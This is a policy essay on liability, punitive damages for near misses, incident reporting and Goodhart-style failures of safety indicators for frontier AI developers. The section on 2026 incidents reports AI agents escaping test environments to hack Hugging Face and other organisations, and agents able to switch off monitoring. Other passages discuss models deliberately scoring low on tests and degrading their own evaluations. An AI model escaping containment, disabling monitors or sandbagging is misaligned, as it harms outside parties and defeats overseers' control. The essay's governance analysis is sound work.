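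Under the more common negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This can produce the same level of care, but the court has to work out how much care was due and how much the firm took, which again requires process metrics. The rule also doesn't limit the amount of risky activity, because a developer that met the standard would pay nothing for the remaining risk, however many dangerous models it trained.

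### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) lists four factors that decide between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

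The best argument for liability in frontier AI is that developers know their own systems better than regulators do. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this makes developers far better placed to balance safety against innovation. But developers can still underestimate the risk. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, even perfect liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

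A victim can sue only if they can find out who caused the harm. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system and company. This is plausible for harm from a chatbot's advice, but less so for an attack with a stolen model. The standard correction for harms that escape liability is to raise damages in the cases where a firm is held liable. If a firm has a probability q of being held liable for a harm of size h, Shavell's formula sets damages at h/q, so a firm that is held liable half the time pays double. Raising damages does not help if the firm cannot pay even h.

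Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must watch safe firms as well as dangerous ones. This advantage matters a great deal when there are millions of drivers to watch, but very little when there are five to ten frontier developers. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

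Shavell (1983) finds that actual law broadly follows these considerations, with liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment. By that reasoning, a chatbot's bad advice should be handled through liability and a biological weapon through regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung similarly proposed that, for frontier AI, liability serve mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, though his case depends on whether he can solve the problem of developers that cannot pay.

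### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion risks causing $5 trillion of harm. It can lose at most $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to limit harm beyond that amount. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one.

The effect on safety spending can be large. A safety programme might, for example, cost $4 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of the $5 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

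| Who bears the cost | Expected yearly loss without the programme | With the programme | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Developer under strict liability | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer under negligence, if courts require the programme | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |

The programme is clearly worth having, but a developer under strict liability would turn it down. Under negligence, the developer would adopt it, because taking due care removes its liability altogether. Shavell proves a general version of this result, which is a problem for supporters of strict liability. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that the programme was the right standard of care, and there is little agreement on what that standard would be for frontier AI.

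Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. If insurers can observe how careful each firm is, they will charge careful firms lower premiums. If they can't, Shavell's model predicts that a firm with compulsory full cover will take no care at all, since it no longer risks even its own assets. No plausible private policy would cover $5 trillion. A government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the worst case, but that would exclude every developer, including those willing to pay for the expected harm. Other proposals would collect money before any harm occurs, through fees for government indemnity or payments that a developer forfeits after an incident.

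### Weil's answer: charge for the disaster that nearly happened

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers are strictly liable. He argues that the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all.

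Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so he would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to find volunteers, and deceives or pressures people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to behave this way, and a more capable system with the same fault might have hidden the fault until it could do far more damage. The court would therefore charge for both the patients' injuries and the risk of the larger disaster.

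The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. For awards to cover the expected cost of a $5 trillion disaster, the average award has to be $5 trillion divided by the number of successful near-miss cases per disaster.

| Successful near-miss cases per disaster | Punitive damages in each | Share of a $500 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | 1% |
| 100 | $50 billion | 10% |
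| 10 | $500 billion | 100% |

If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 percent and there were 1,000 near misses for each disaster, the developer would face about ten cases a year and pay $50 billion in total, which equals the expected harm. A programme that halved the rate of both disasters and near misses would save the developer $25 billion, the same as it saves society, so the developer would be willing to spend $4 billion on it. If there were only ten near misses for each disaster, a single award would bankrupt the company. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail in that case, and suggests that approval regulation like that for drugs might be needed as a backstop. He also accepts that liability would not lead developers to fund enough safety research that benefits everyone, and would add prizes or subsidies.

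### What a court would have to estimate

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the total expected harm that nobody could collect damages for. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensation due to everyone the system harmed. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, E_P is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all injuries that courts can compensate.

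Suppose a system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, N is $80 billion. A plaintiff who suffered 5 percent of the compensable harm, from an injury half as closely connected to the risk as the average injury, would receive $2 billion. But if one side's expert puts the chance at 1 in 10 million and the other's at 1 in 100,000, N could range from $8 billion to $800 billion.

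To narrow that range, Weil would use model evaluations. For each route to a disaster, testers would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would take that route if it could. Adding up the expected harm gives a lower limit for N. The court would have to judge the risk as it appeared when the developer trained or released the model. This method relies on the same evaluation indicators as a test-based licence and has the same weaknesses. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) points out that under ordinary liability the state does not have to work out expected harm, and this method gives up that advantage. Testers can at least use the incident to decide where to look.

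Trout doubts that courts could do this well. He expects their estimates to be improvised and inconsistent, and thinks a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. He also warns that the scheme may violate constitutional due process. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He therefore thinks a legislature is more likely than the courts to adopt his scheme. A statute would also give developers notice before the first case.

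Weil also concedes a Goodhart problem in the comments under his summary of the proposal. Developers might work hard to eliminate the near misses while doing little about the disasters. For example, a company could stop its agents from causing trouble during tests by isolating the tests better, then release a model with the same tendencies. Weil would give heavy weight to E_P, so that an injury leads to large damages only if preventing it would also have reduced the larger risk. This is right in principle, but E_P is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

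### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

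Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has since said that its systems also broke into places they shouldn't have (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), so such incidents are no longer confined to the two companies with the best governance ratings.

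Authorities can learn far more about a developer from near misses than from the absence of catastrophes. In the earlier example, three years without a catastrophe raised the probability that a developer was careful only from 50 to 51 percent. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, a careful developer will average 0.6 near misses in three years and a careless one will average 6. Three years without a near miss would then raise the probability to more than 99 percent, provided the authorities hear about every near miss.

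A near miss must also be evidence of the larger danger, and people disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes two readings. If the system escaped on its own, the whole industry has a new problem, but if an engineer set up the test environment badly, the attack was one company's mistake. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued for the first reading, which would also cost OpenAI more. Both could be partly true, since a badly configured test gave the agents an opportunity and they used it to attack an outside company. In Weil's scheme, the damages would depend on the extent to which better precautions against such an escape would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

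California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as well as $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

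The suit shows that a public authority can act on a near miss without waiting for the victim to sue. The nuisance claim resembles Weil's idea, because it depends on weighing the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value. But the civil penalty could be tiny as a price for risk. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and surrendering profits could cost OpenAI much more, but that amount would depend on what OpenAI had gained, not on the harm it had risked. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter most, and a judge would then be regulating the company's methods.

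### Why incident counts can mislead

Nobody outside OpenAI knew about most of these incidents. According to California's complaint, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the suit, about a third of the 80 it reported to investigators. Even the larger number includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and chose to classify as losses of control, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks.

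Victims may not be able to supply information that developers have not disclosed. Cameron's *The five-day gap* notes that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and found out when OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Three days later, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Developers can miss incidents too. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

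An incident count is therefore a proxy that depends on how often things go wrong, how well the developer detects problems, and how much it discloses. In the example above, the careless developer has ten times as many near misses as the careful one. If it detects or discloses only a tenth of them, both developers will report an average of 0.6 near misses in three years, and nobody will be able to tell them apart from the reports. If it hides even more, it will look safer than the careful developer.

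A charge for each reported incident gives developers more reason to conceal incidents. California's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other developers' lawyers will see that disclosures can be used against them. Suppose the penalty for an incident is $10 million, whether the developer reports it or the authorities discover it, and the authorities would discover a concealed incident 10 percent of the time. Reporting costs $10 million and concealment costs an average of $1 million, so a developer that cares only about money will conceal the incident.

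### Rewarding prompt reports and punishing concealment

Supporters reply that the law can set a lower charge for incidents that developers report promptly and a higher one for those they hide. Reporting is cheaper when R is less than q(F + K), where R is the charge after a prompt report, F is the ordinary penalty, K is the extra penalty for concealment and q is the chance of discovery. With an 80 percent discount for prompt reports and an extra $30 million for concealment, reporting the incident above would cost $2 million, and hiding it would cost an average of $4 million.

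Better detection also discourages concealment. If employees who speak up raised the chance of discovery to 30 percent, concealment would cost an average of $3 million even without the extra penalty. CalMatters reported in November 2026 that a panel convened by California's governor had recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The panel also recommended widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A short deadline makes it easier to distinguish a developer that reports voluntarily from one that expects exposure.

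The discount weakens the developer's reason to prevent incidents, because it cuts the penalty for causing one from $10 million to $2 million. Some of that reason would remain if the discount applied only to penalties and the developer still had to compensate victims in full. But Weil intends punitive damages to supply most of the incentive to prevent catastrophes, so a large discount on them would undermine his scheme, while a small one might not persuade anyone to report.

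Penalties for concealment also don't apply to incidents the developer never noticed, so they may discourage monitoring. This concern is realistic. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reports. The law would have to require monitoring and let an outsider check its quality, which would regulate at least one method that supporters of liability wanted to leave to developers.

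## The case against attaching money or permission to indicators

A developer is most likely to report its incidents frankly when doing so won't harm it. Some critics apply this reasoning to every process metric. They accept that regulators can learn a good deal from audits, risk plans and test scores, but expect much of that value to disappear once money or permission depends on the results. They would have governments collect the information without tying licences, payments or charges to it.

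In the first example, careful developers passed the audit 80 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent, so a pass raised the probability that a developer was careful from 50 to 67 percent. Suppose a licence now depends on the audit, and careless developers hire consultants to teach them how to pass. If their pass rate rises to 75 percent and nothing else about them changes, a pass raises the probability only to 52 percent, barely more than three years without a catastrophe did. A regulator that still uses the old figures is worse off than one with no audit, because it thinks a developer that passes is 67 percent likely to be careful.

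In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that regularities seen in statistics are likely to break down when officials try to use them for control. In the same decade, the social scientist Donald Campbell expected that the more people used a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it would invite corruption and distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell was describing people who tamper with a measure, while Goodhart's claim also covers regularities that collapse even if everyone is honest.

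### Four ways an indicator can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often treat as one. The mildest, called regressional, arises because every score mixes the quality a regulator cares about with some error, so choosing the highest scorers partly selects for lucky errors. If real differences between developers and errors in their scores are equally large and both follow a bell curve, a developer that scores 20 points above average will on average be only 10 points better. A regulator that awarded a safety contract to the top scorer would usually get a developer somewhat less safe than its score suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats this as the easiest variant to correct, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score.

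Extremal failure happens when pressure pushes scores outside the range in which anyone has checked what they mean. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings no longer predict damage as lower ones do. Similarly, a licensing authority might have established that models with low scores on a hacking test could not hack, but only by studying models too weak to recognise a test. A dangerous model that does recognise the test could later deliberately score low.

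In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between an indicator and safety. Careful developers tend to write detailed safety frameworks because they have thought hard about their risks. If the regulator sends every applicant a detailed template, all the frameworks will be detailed, and detail will no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the templates do some good.

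Campbell was concerned with adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly invented story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a government paid developers for each security flaw they fixed, their early versions might contain more flaws that were easy to fix.

Only the adversarial variant requires bad faith, so harsher penalties for dishonesty would not reduce the other three. A regulator can deal with regressional failure by discounting scores, and with extremal failure by rechecking its tests on each new generation of models. Causal failure is harder to prevent, because many licence conditions exist to require a practice. Once the regulator makes a practice compulsory, it can at least stop using it as evidence of care.

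AI is unusual in that the system being tested, as well as its developer, can act on the measure. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system would move from exploiting gaps in its evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They support this with only a partial formal analysis, but California alleges that OpenAI found agents able to switch off monitoring, which is the ability such a system would need.

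### How much pressure a score can take

Mathematically, a target can remain useful under pressure, although Goodhart's law is sometimes quoted as if every target were useless. Let G be the real goal, M the measured score and ξ the error, so that M = G + ξ. We can represent pressure on the score by admitting only cases where M exceeds some threshold m, and raising m.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a very weak version of the law when errors follow a bell curve. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the result to errors that are correlated with the goal. When real quality, G, varies more than error, raising the threshold, m, keeps raising average quality. If G and the error are independent and G has twice the variance, the average G above a high threshold is about two-thirds of m.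 However, the correlation between the metric, M, and G among developers above the threshold shrinks towards zero as m rises. A demanding pass mark would therefore still select good developers, but the regulator could learn little by ranking those that passed.

The result changes if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the highest scores can then be negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. With one choice of settings, doubling the threshold cuts average quality to about a quarter, so a stricter regulator would get worse developers.

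Nobody knows which case describes AI licensing, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how such errors are distributed. Ordinary scoring mistakes are probably closer to the bell curve. Deliberate gaming can produce much bigger errors, because a developer that obtains the questions in advance can turn a failing score into a perfect one. The risk of such large errors is a reason to prefer a moderate pass mark to a prize for the highest score, since the prize goes to the developer with the largest sum of quality and error.

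### When rewarded work displaces other work

Rewarding an indicator can do harm even if the indicator stays perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may respond by teaching more of the basic skills in the test, and the scores may accurately reflect this. But critics feared that teachers would make time for it by spending less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

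An AI developer's safety staff could face the same choice between running the tests that count towards a licence and looking for dangers that no test covers. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour of measured work and B₂ the value of an hour of unmeasured work. Let d be the number of unmeasured hours that staff give up for each extra measured hour. Setting measurement error aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per measured hour reduces to:

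reward = B₁ − d × B₂

Suppose a measured hour is worth 1, an unmeasured hour is worth 3, and each extra measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one (d = 0.5). The best reward is then 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so the regulator should discourage the measured work even though it is useful and perfectly measured. If running the standard tests instead gives staff ideas, so that each measured hour leads to an extra half-hour of open-ended searching, d is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 2.5. People who argue about licence conditions in general terms often disagree about whether d is positive or negative without noticing.

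The most extreme result arises when staff don't mind how they divide their hours. Suppose a team of 100 people will split its time as the regulator asks, and the safety value is x(100 − x) when x people do measured work and the rest do unmeasured work. An even split yields 2,500. Any bonus for measured work alone, however small, moves all 100 people to it, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this. They use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. The owner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract.

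Evidence from ordinary employers supports both the prediction and its limits. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, recounts that the University of Rochester's business school changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, by contrast, cites a windshield-fitting company that raised output by switching from salaries to piece rates. He doubts that many jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor. Frontier safety work is certainly neither narrow nor easy to monitor.

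Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some thinking skills without a bonus. If an AI developer does no unmeasured safety work, rewarding measured work can only help, because there is no unmeasured work to displace. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the most conscientious developers, because a badly designed licence might crowd out their best work.

The argument for a fixed wage also depends on the principal controlling the agent's other incentives. A school can pay its teachers a flat salary for everything they do, but a regulator cannot do this for an AI developer, because customers and investors already reward the developer heavily for capability and speed. If safety work earned no reward, those incentives would remain and the developer would put capability and speed ahead of safety. Another response is to limit the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom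 find that employers should restrict outside work most severely when the main job is hard to measure. A rule that slowed releases might likewise protect safety work without anyone having to score it.

They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. A developer could hire an outside laboratory to run the standard tests and keep its own researchers on fixed salaries to look for unfamiliar dangers. The separation would be imperfect, because the developer could still move money between the two.

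### How strongly to reward a distorted indicator

Rewards can also go to effort that achieves little. Gibbons sets out a simple model, drawing on work by Feltham and Xie and by the economist George Baker. Suppose a developer puts effort a₁ into documentation and a₂ into looking for unknown dangers. The two efforts contribute to safety in the proportions f = (1, 3) but raise the indicator in the proportions g = (3, 1), so the indicator gives more weight to documentation. Effort costs the developer ½(a₁² + a₂²), and the government pays b for each point on the indicator.

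1. The developer chooses its efforts to maximise b(3a₁ + a₂) − ½(a₁² + a₂²). It sets a₁ = 3b and a₂ = b, and so puts three times as much effort into documentation as into the search.
2. The safety value is a₁ + 3a₂ = 6b, and the effort costs ½(9b² + b²) = 5b².
3. The net value is 6b − 5b², which is highest when b = 0.6. The general formula for the best rate is f·g/g·g, which here is (1 × 3 + 3 × 1)/(3² + 1²), or 6/10.

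If the government could see effort and pay for it directly, it would ask for efforts of 1 and 3. These would produce a safety value of 10 at a cost of 5, for a net value of 5.

| Reward rate, b | Documentation effort | Search effort | Safety value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
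| 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Effort visible | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At a rate of 2 the scheme loses 8, but safety is higher than in any other row. The loss comes from the high cost of documentation. In this model, rewarding the indicator never reduces safety, because each kind of effort has a separate cost. Gibbons notes that this assumption leaves out tasks that compete for attention, the case that worries Holmstrom and Milgrom. Critics can therefore cite the linear model to argue that indicators waste money, but they need the multitask model to argue that indicators reduce safety.

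The best rate yields a net value of 1.8, only 36 percent of the 5 that would be achieved if effort were visible. That share depends on the angle between f and g, so a better indicator can raise it but adjusting the rate can't. If the indicator responded in the proportions (1, 2), the best rate would be 1.4 and the net value 4.9. A government would gain far more from a better indicator like this than from fine-tuning its payments.

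Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Gibbons uses this analysis to show that an indicator can be highly correlated with an outcome and still be a bad basis for pay, contrary to a common assumption. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager paid on earnings can still neglect the long term. Similarly, developers with good governance scores might cause less harm only because they sell to cautious customers, in which case paying other developers to raise their scores would not prevent any harm. Even a record of catastrophes long enough to show that an indicator correlates with safety would not show that paying developers to improve the indicator makes them safer.

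The best rate can also change after the payer sets it. Suppose developers find software that doubles how much each unit of documentation effort raises the indicator, without making anyone safer, so that g becomes (6, 1). At the old rate of 0.6 the scheme would now lose 1.26, and the best rate would fall to about 0.24. The payer therefore has to keep checking how developers raise the indicator.

A government that counts only its own gains would pay even less. The rate of 0.6 maximises the combined benefit to both sides, and assumes that the government can recover some of the developer's profit through a fixed fee. Thiele's formula for an agent from whom the principal cannot collect money halves the rate. In the original example, the government would pay 0.3, giving up some safety to keep more of the benefit.

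### Injury rates and safety bonuses

Hazardous industries have long rewarded good results on safety indicators, but their worst accidents show that these indicators can be a poor guide to safety. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in its 2007 report that relying on the site's low personal-injury rate had failed to give a true picture of its process safety, meaning its control over fires, explosions and toxic releases. An independent panel on BP's American refineries similarly found that year that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

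An injury rate mostly reflects slips, falls and cuts, which a refinery can reduce with better boots and handrails while its pressure vessels corrode. According to the Board, the refinery's bonus plan based 50 percent of the bonus on cost and 10 percent on safety, which it measured by the injury rate alone.

In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company told shareholders in 2011 that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and it paid executives safety bonuses on that basis. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

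A company can earn a bonus for reducing total injuries even in a year when an explosion kills some of its workers. For example, a company with 20,000 workers and 0.8 recorded injuries per 100 workers would have 160 injuries a year. An explosion that killed 11 people would raise that total by 7 percent, but a 10 percent fall in minor injuries would more than offset the increase. Similarly, a developer that earned a bonus for reducing its total number of AI incidents could offset the theft of a model by preventing a few dozen chatbot errors.

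In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue that bonuses in hazardous industries tend to focus managers on production, cost and minor injuries rather than major accidents. They also argue that people whose pay depends on a figure are tempted to improve the figure without improving what it measures. They would redesign the bonuses around work on major hazards rather than abolish them all.

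The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised a related concern in a 1991 policy statement on economic performance incentives. State regulators were linking electricity companies' earnings to how much power their nuclear plants produced, and the Commission worried about schemes that measured performance over short periods or had sharp thresholds between reward and penalty. Under such a scheme, an operator just short of its target in December has a strong reason to delay a shutdown for repairs until January. These incentives rewarded output, not safety, so they are more like an AI developer's incentive to release a model quickly than a payment for safety.

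None of this proves that bonuses caused the accidents. Many refineries and rigs had similar schemes and did not explode, and investigators look hardest at the ones that did. The Commission was also warning of a disaster that had not happened. But the accidents do show that an indicator of common, minor harm can keep improving until a catastrophe occurs. That is troubling for AI, because the incidents frequent enough to count are mostly not the ones a licence is meant to prevent.

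### Rules that outlast their proxies

A proxy can fail even when no one is paid based on it or manipulates it, because the technology it describes has changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws that rely unsuccessfully on a proxy. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats.

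A badly worded rule may cover too much or too little. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but it soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a missile that complied with the text by leaving its orbital path before completing a full circle.

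American export controls on supercomputers are the closest parallel to AI law. The government wanted to keep computers that could help design missiles and nuclear weapons out of hostile hands, and it used processing speed as the proxy. The threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. Officials raised it repeatedly, and by 2000 it was 85,000 million, more than 400 times higher. By then anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls based on this measure stayed in force until 2006.

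Several AI laws identify the models they cover by the computing power used in training. LawAI expects such thresholds to become both too broad and too narrow, as computing gets cheaper and developers achieve more with less of it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard of image recognition fell from $1,000 to $5. Thresholds may already be too narrow, since OpenAI's o1-mini was highly capable but probably below the one in California's vetoed bill.

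LawAI recommends using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose in its text so that courts and officials do not mistake the proxy for the goal, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still works, and updating it quickly. The first recommendation helps least with catastrophic risk. LawAI's example of a direct rule is American antitrust law, which prohibits restraints of trade. A court can examine a restraint of trade after it happens, which no one can do with a catastrophe that a developer averted.

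The other remedies are practical, though LawAI acknowledges their weaknesses. There is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. Agencies can update rules quickly. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions that complied with the rule. The Commerce Department announced a ban on those versions a year later, and it took effect in less than a week. But a year is a long time in AI, and frequent changes would make it harder for a developer to know what its licence requires.

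### The alternatives also depend on signals

Supporters of conditions reply that no policy avoids indicators. Courts that charge for near misses rely on incident reports and estimates of what might have happened. Customers who choose a developer for its reputation rely on published scores and news stories. Even if a government only publishes indicators, developers have something to gain or lose from them, because investors and recruits will read the results. Keeping the results confidential would reduce the pressure, but it would also prevent outsiders from spotting errors.

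Officials could rely on their own judgement instead of a fixed score, as many employers do. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. An experienced inspector might notice that a developer's safety staff had stopped asking awkward questions. But the inspector is also using signals, which are less explicit and may be hard for applicants to contest. Gibbons points out that no court can enforce such bargains, so both sides have to value their reputations enough to honour them. A government that may lose the next election cannot easily promise how its successor will use that discretion.

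If signals are unavoidable, the question is how strongly to reward them. In the linear example, every rate between 0 and 1.2 is better than no reward, and only higher rates do net harm. This is a good reason not to reject a modest payment just because its indicator is imperfect. The argument is weaker where measured work displaces something more valuable, because the best reward may then be zero or negative. A payer could check for such displacement by recording how safety staff divide their time before and after a scheme begins.

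The reply is also weaker for licences than for payments. A government can pay a developer slightly more for a slightly better score, but a strict pass mark can make the developer's whole revenue depend on a single point. A developer just below the mark has a very strong incentive to gain that point by any available means, while the licence gives a developer well above it no incentive to improve its score. Gibbons describes the same pattern in pay schemes with a single hurdle, where someone who has already cleared the hurdle has no financial reason to keep working.

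## Paying for actions or results: evidence from farms and forests

Critics of AI indicators doubt that rewarding a proxy will produce the outcome it stands for. Environmental programmes offer a test. For decades, governments have paid farmers and forest owners based on proxies, and researchers have checked what changed on the land.

Landowners choose whether to take part in payments for ecosystem services, and the money may come directly from those who benefit. A hydroelectric company might pay the owners of forest upstream because trees keep silt out of its reservoir. When there are too many beneficiaries to organise, or they could benefit without paying, a government usually pays for them. According to *Scaling Up Biodiversity-Positive Incentives*, a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, at least 28 countries have such programmes, and more than half of the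 programmes run on public money.

### From a farming practice to a bird or a river

A farmer who wants lapwings on a field might change when and how heavily cattle graze it. This alters the height of the grass, and if the new habitat suits the birds, they may nest there and raise chicks. To improve water quality, a farmer might spread less fertiliser. This leaves less surplus nitrogen in the soil, so less nitrate washes into the river. Any of these steps can fail, and a government can base its payment on any of them. The table uses the categories in the OECD's *Making Agri-Environmental Payments More Cost Effective*.

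| Basis of payment | Example of a condition | Why the outcome may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Use less fertiliser | The practice may have little effect on that particular field |
| Performance proxy | Keep surplus nitrogen below 50 kg per hectare | The surplus might not have reached the river anyway |
| Modelled result | Keep estimated nitrogen runoff below 10 kg per hectare | The model may be wrong |
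| Measured result on the farm | Have at least four listed flower species in a meadow | Other wildlife may not benefit |
| Measured result across a landscape | Improve water quality across many farms | Each farmer may leave the work to the others |

Under a modelled-result payment, officials use a model to estimate the runoff from each field, based on the farmer's practices and the site's characteristics, rather than measuring it. The scheme still pays for practices, but mainly those that the model predicts will do the most good, so its accuracy is limited by the model's.

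Most farm schemes pay for actions. The OECD reports that evaluations have generally found that these schemes have limited environmental effects and are poor value for money, often because the prescribed practice is only weakly connected to the result. A rule against mowing before a certain date, for instance, does nothing for birds on a field where they never nest. Studies in the Netherlands found that paying farmers for each clutch of meadow-bird eggs was more cost-effective than paying them to restrict mowing.

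### Most results are proxies too

A clutch of eggs is closer to the desired outcome, surviving chicks, than a mowing date is. Most result-based schemes pay for something further from the outcome than a clutch, because ecologists cannot count every living thing in a meadow and have to use an indicator. In *Biodiversity indicators for result-based agri-environmental schemes*, Elmiger, Finger and colleagues (2022) reviewed the indicators scientists had proposed and those already in use. They found that most are lists of plants used to indicate the diversity of plant species in grassland.

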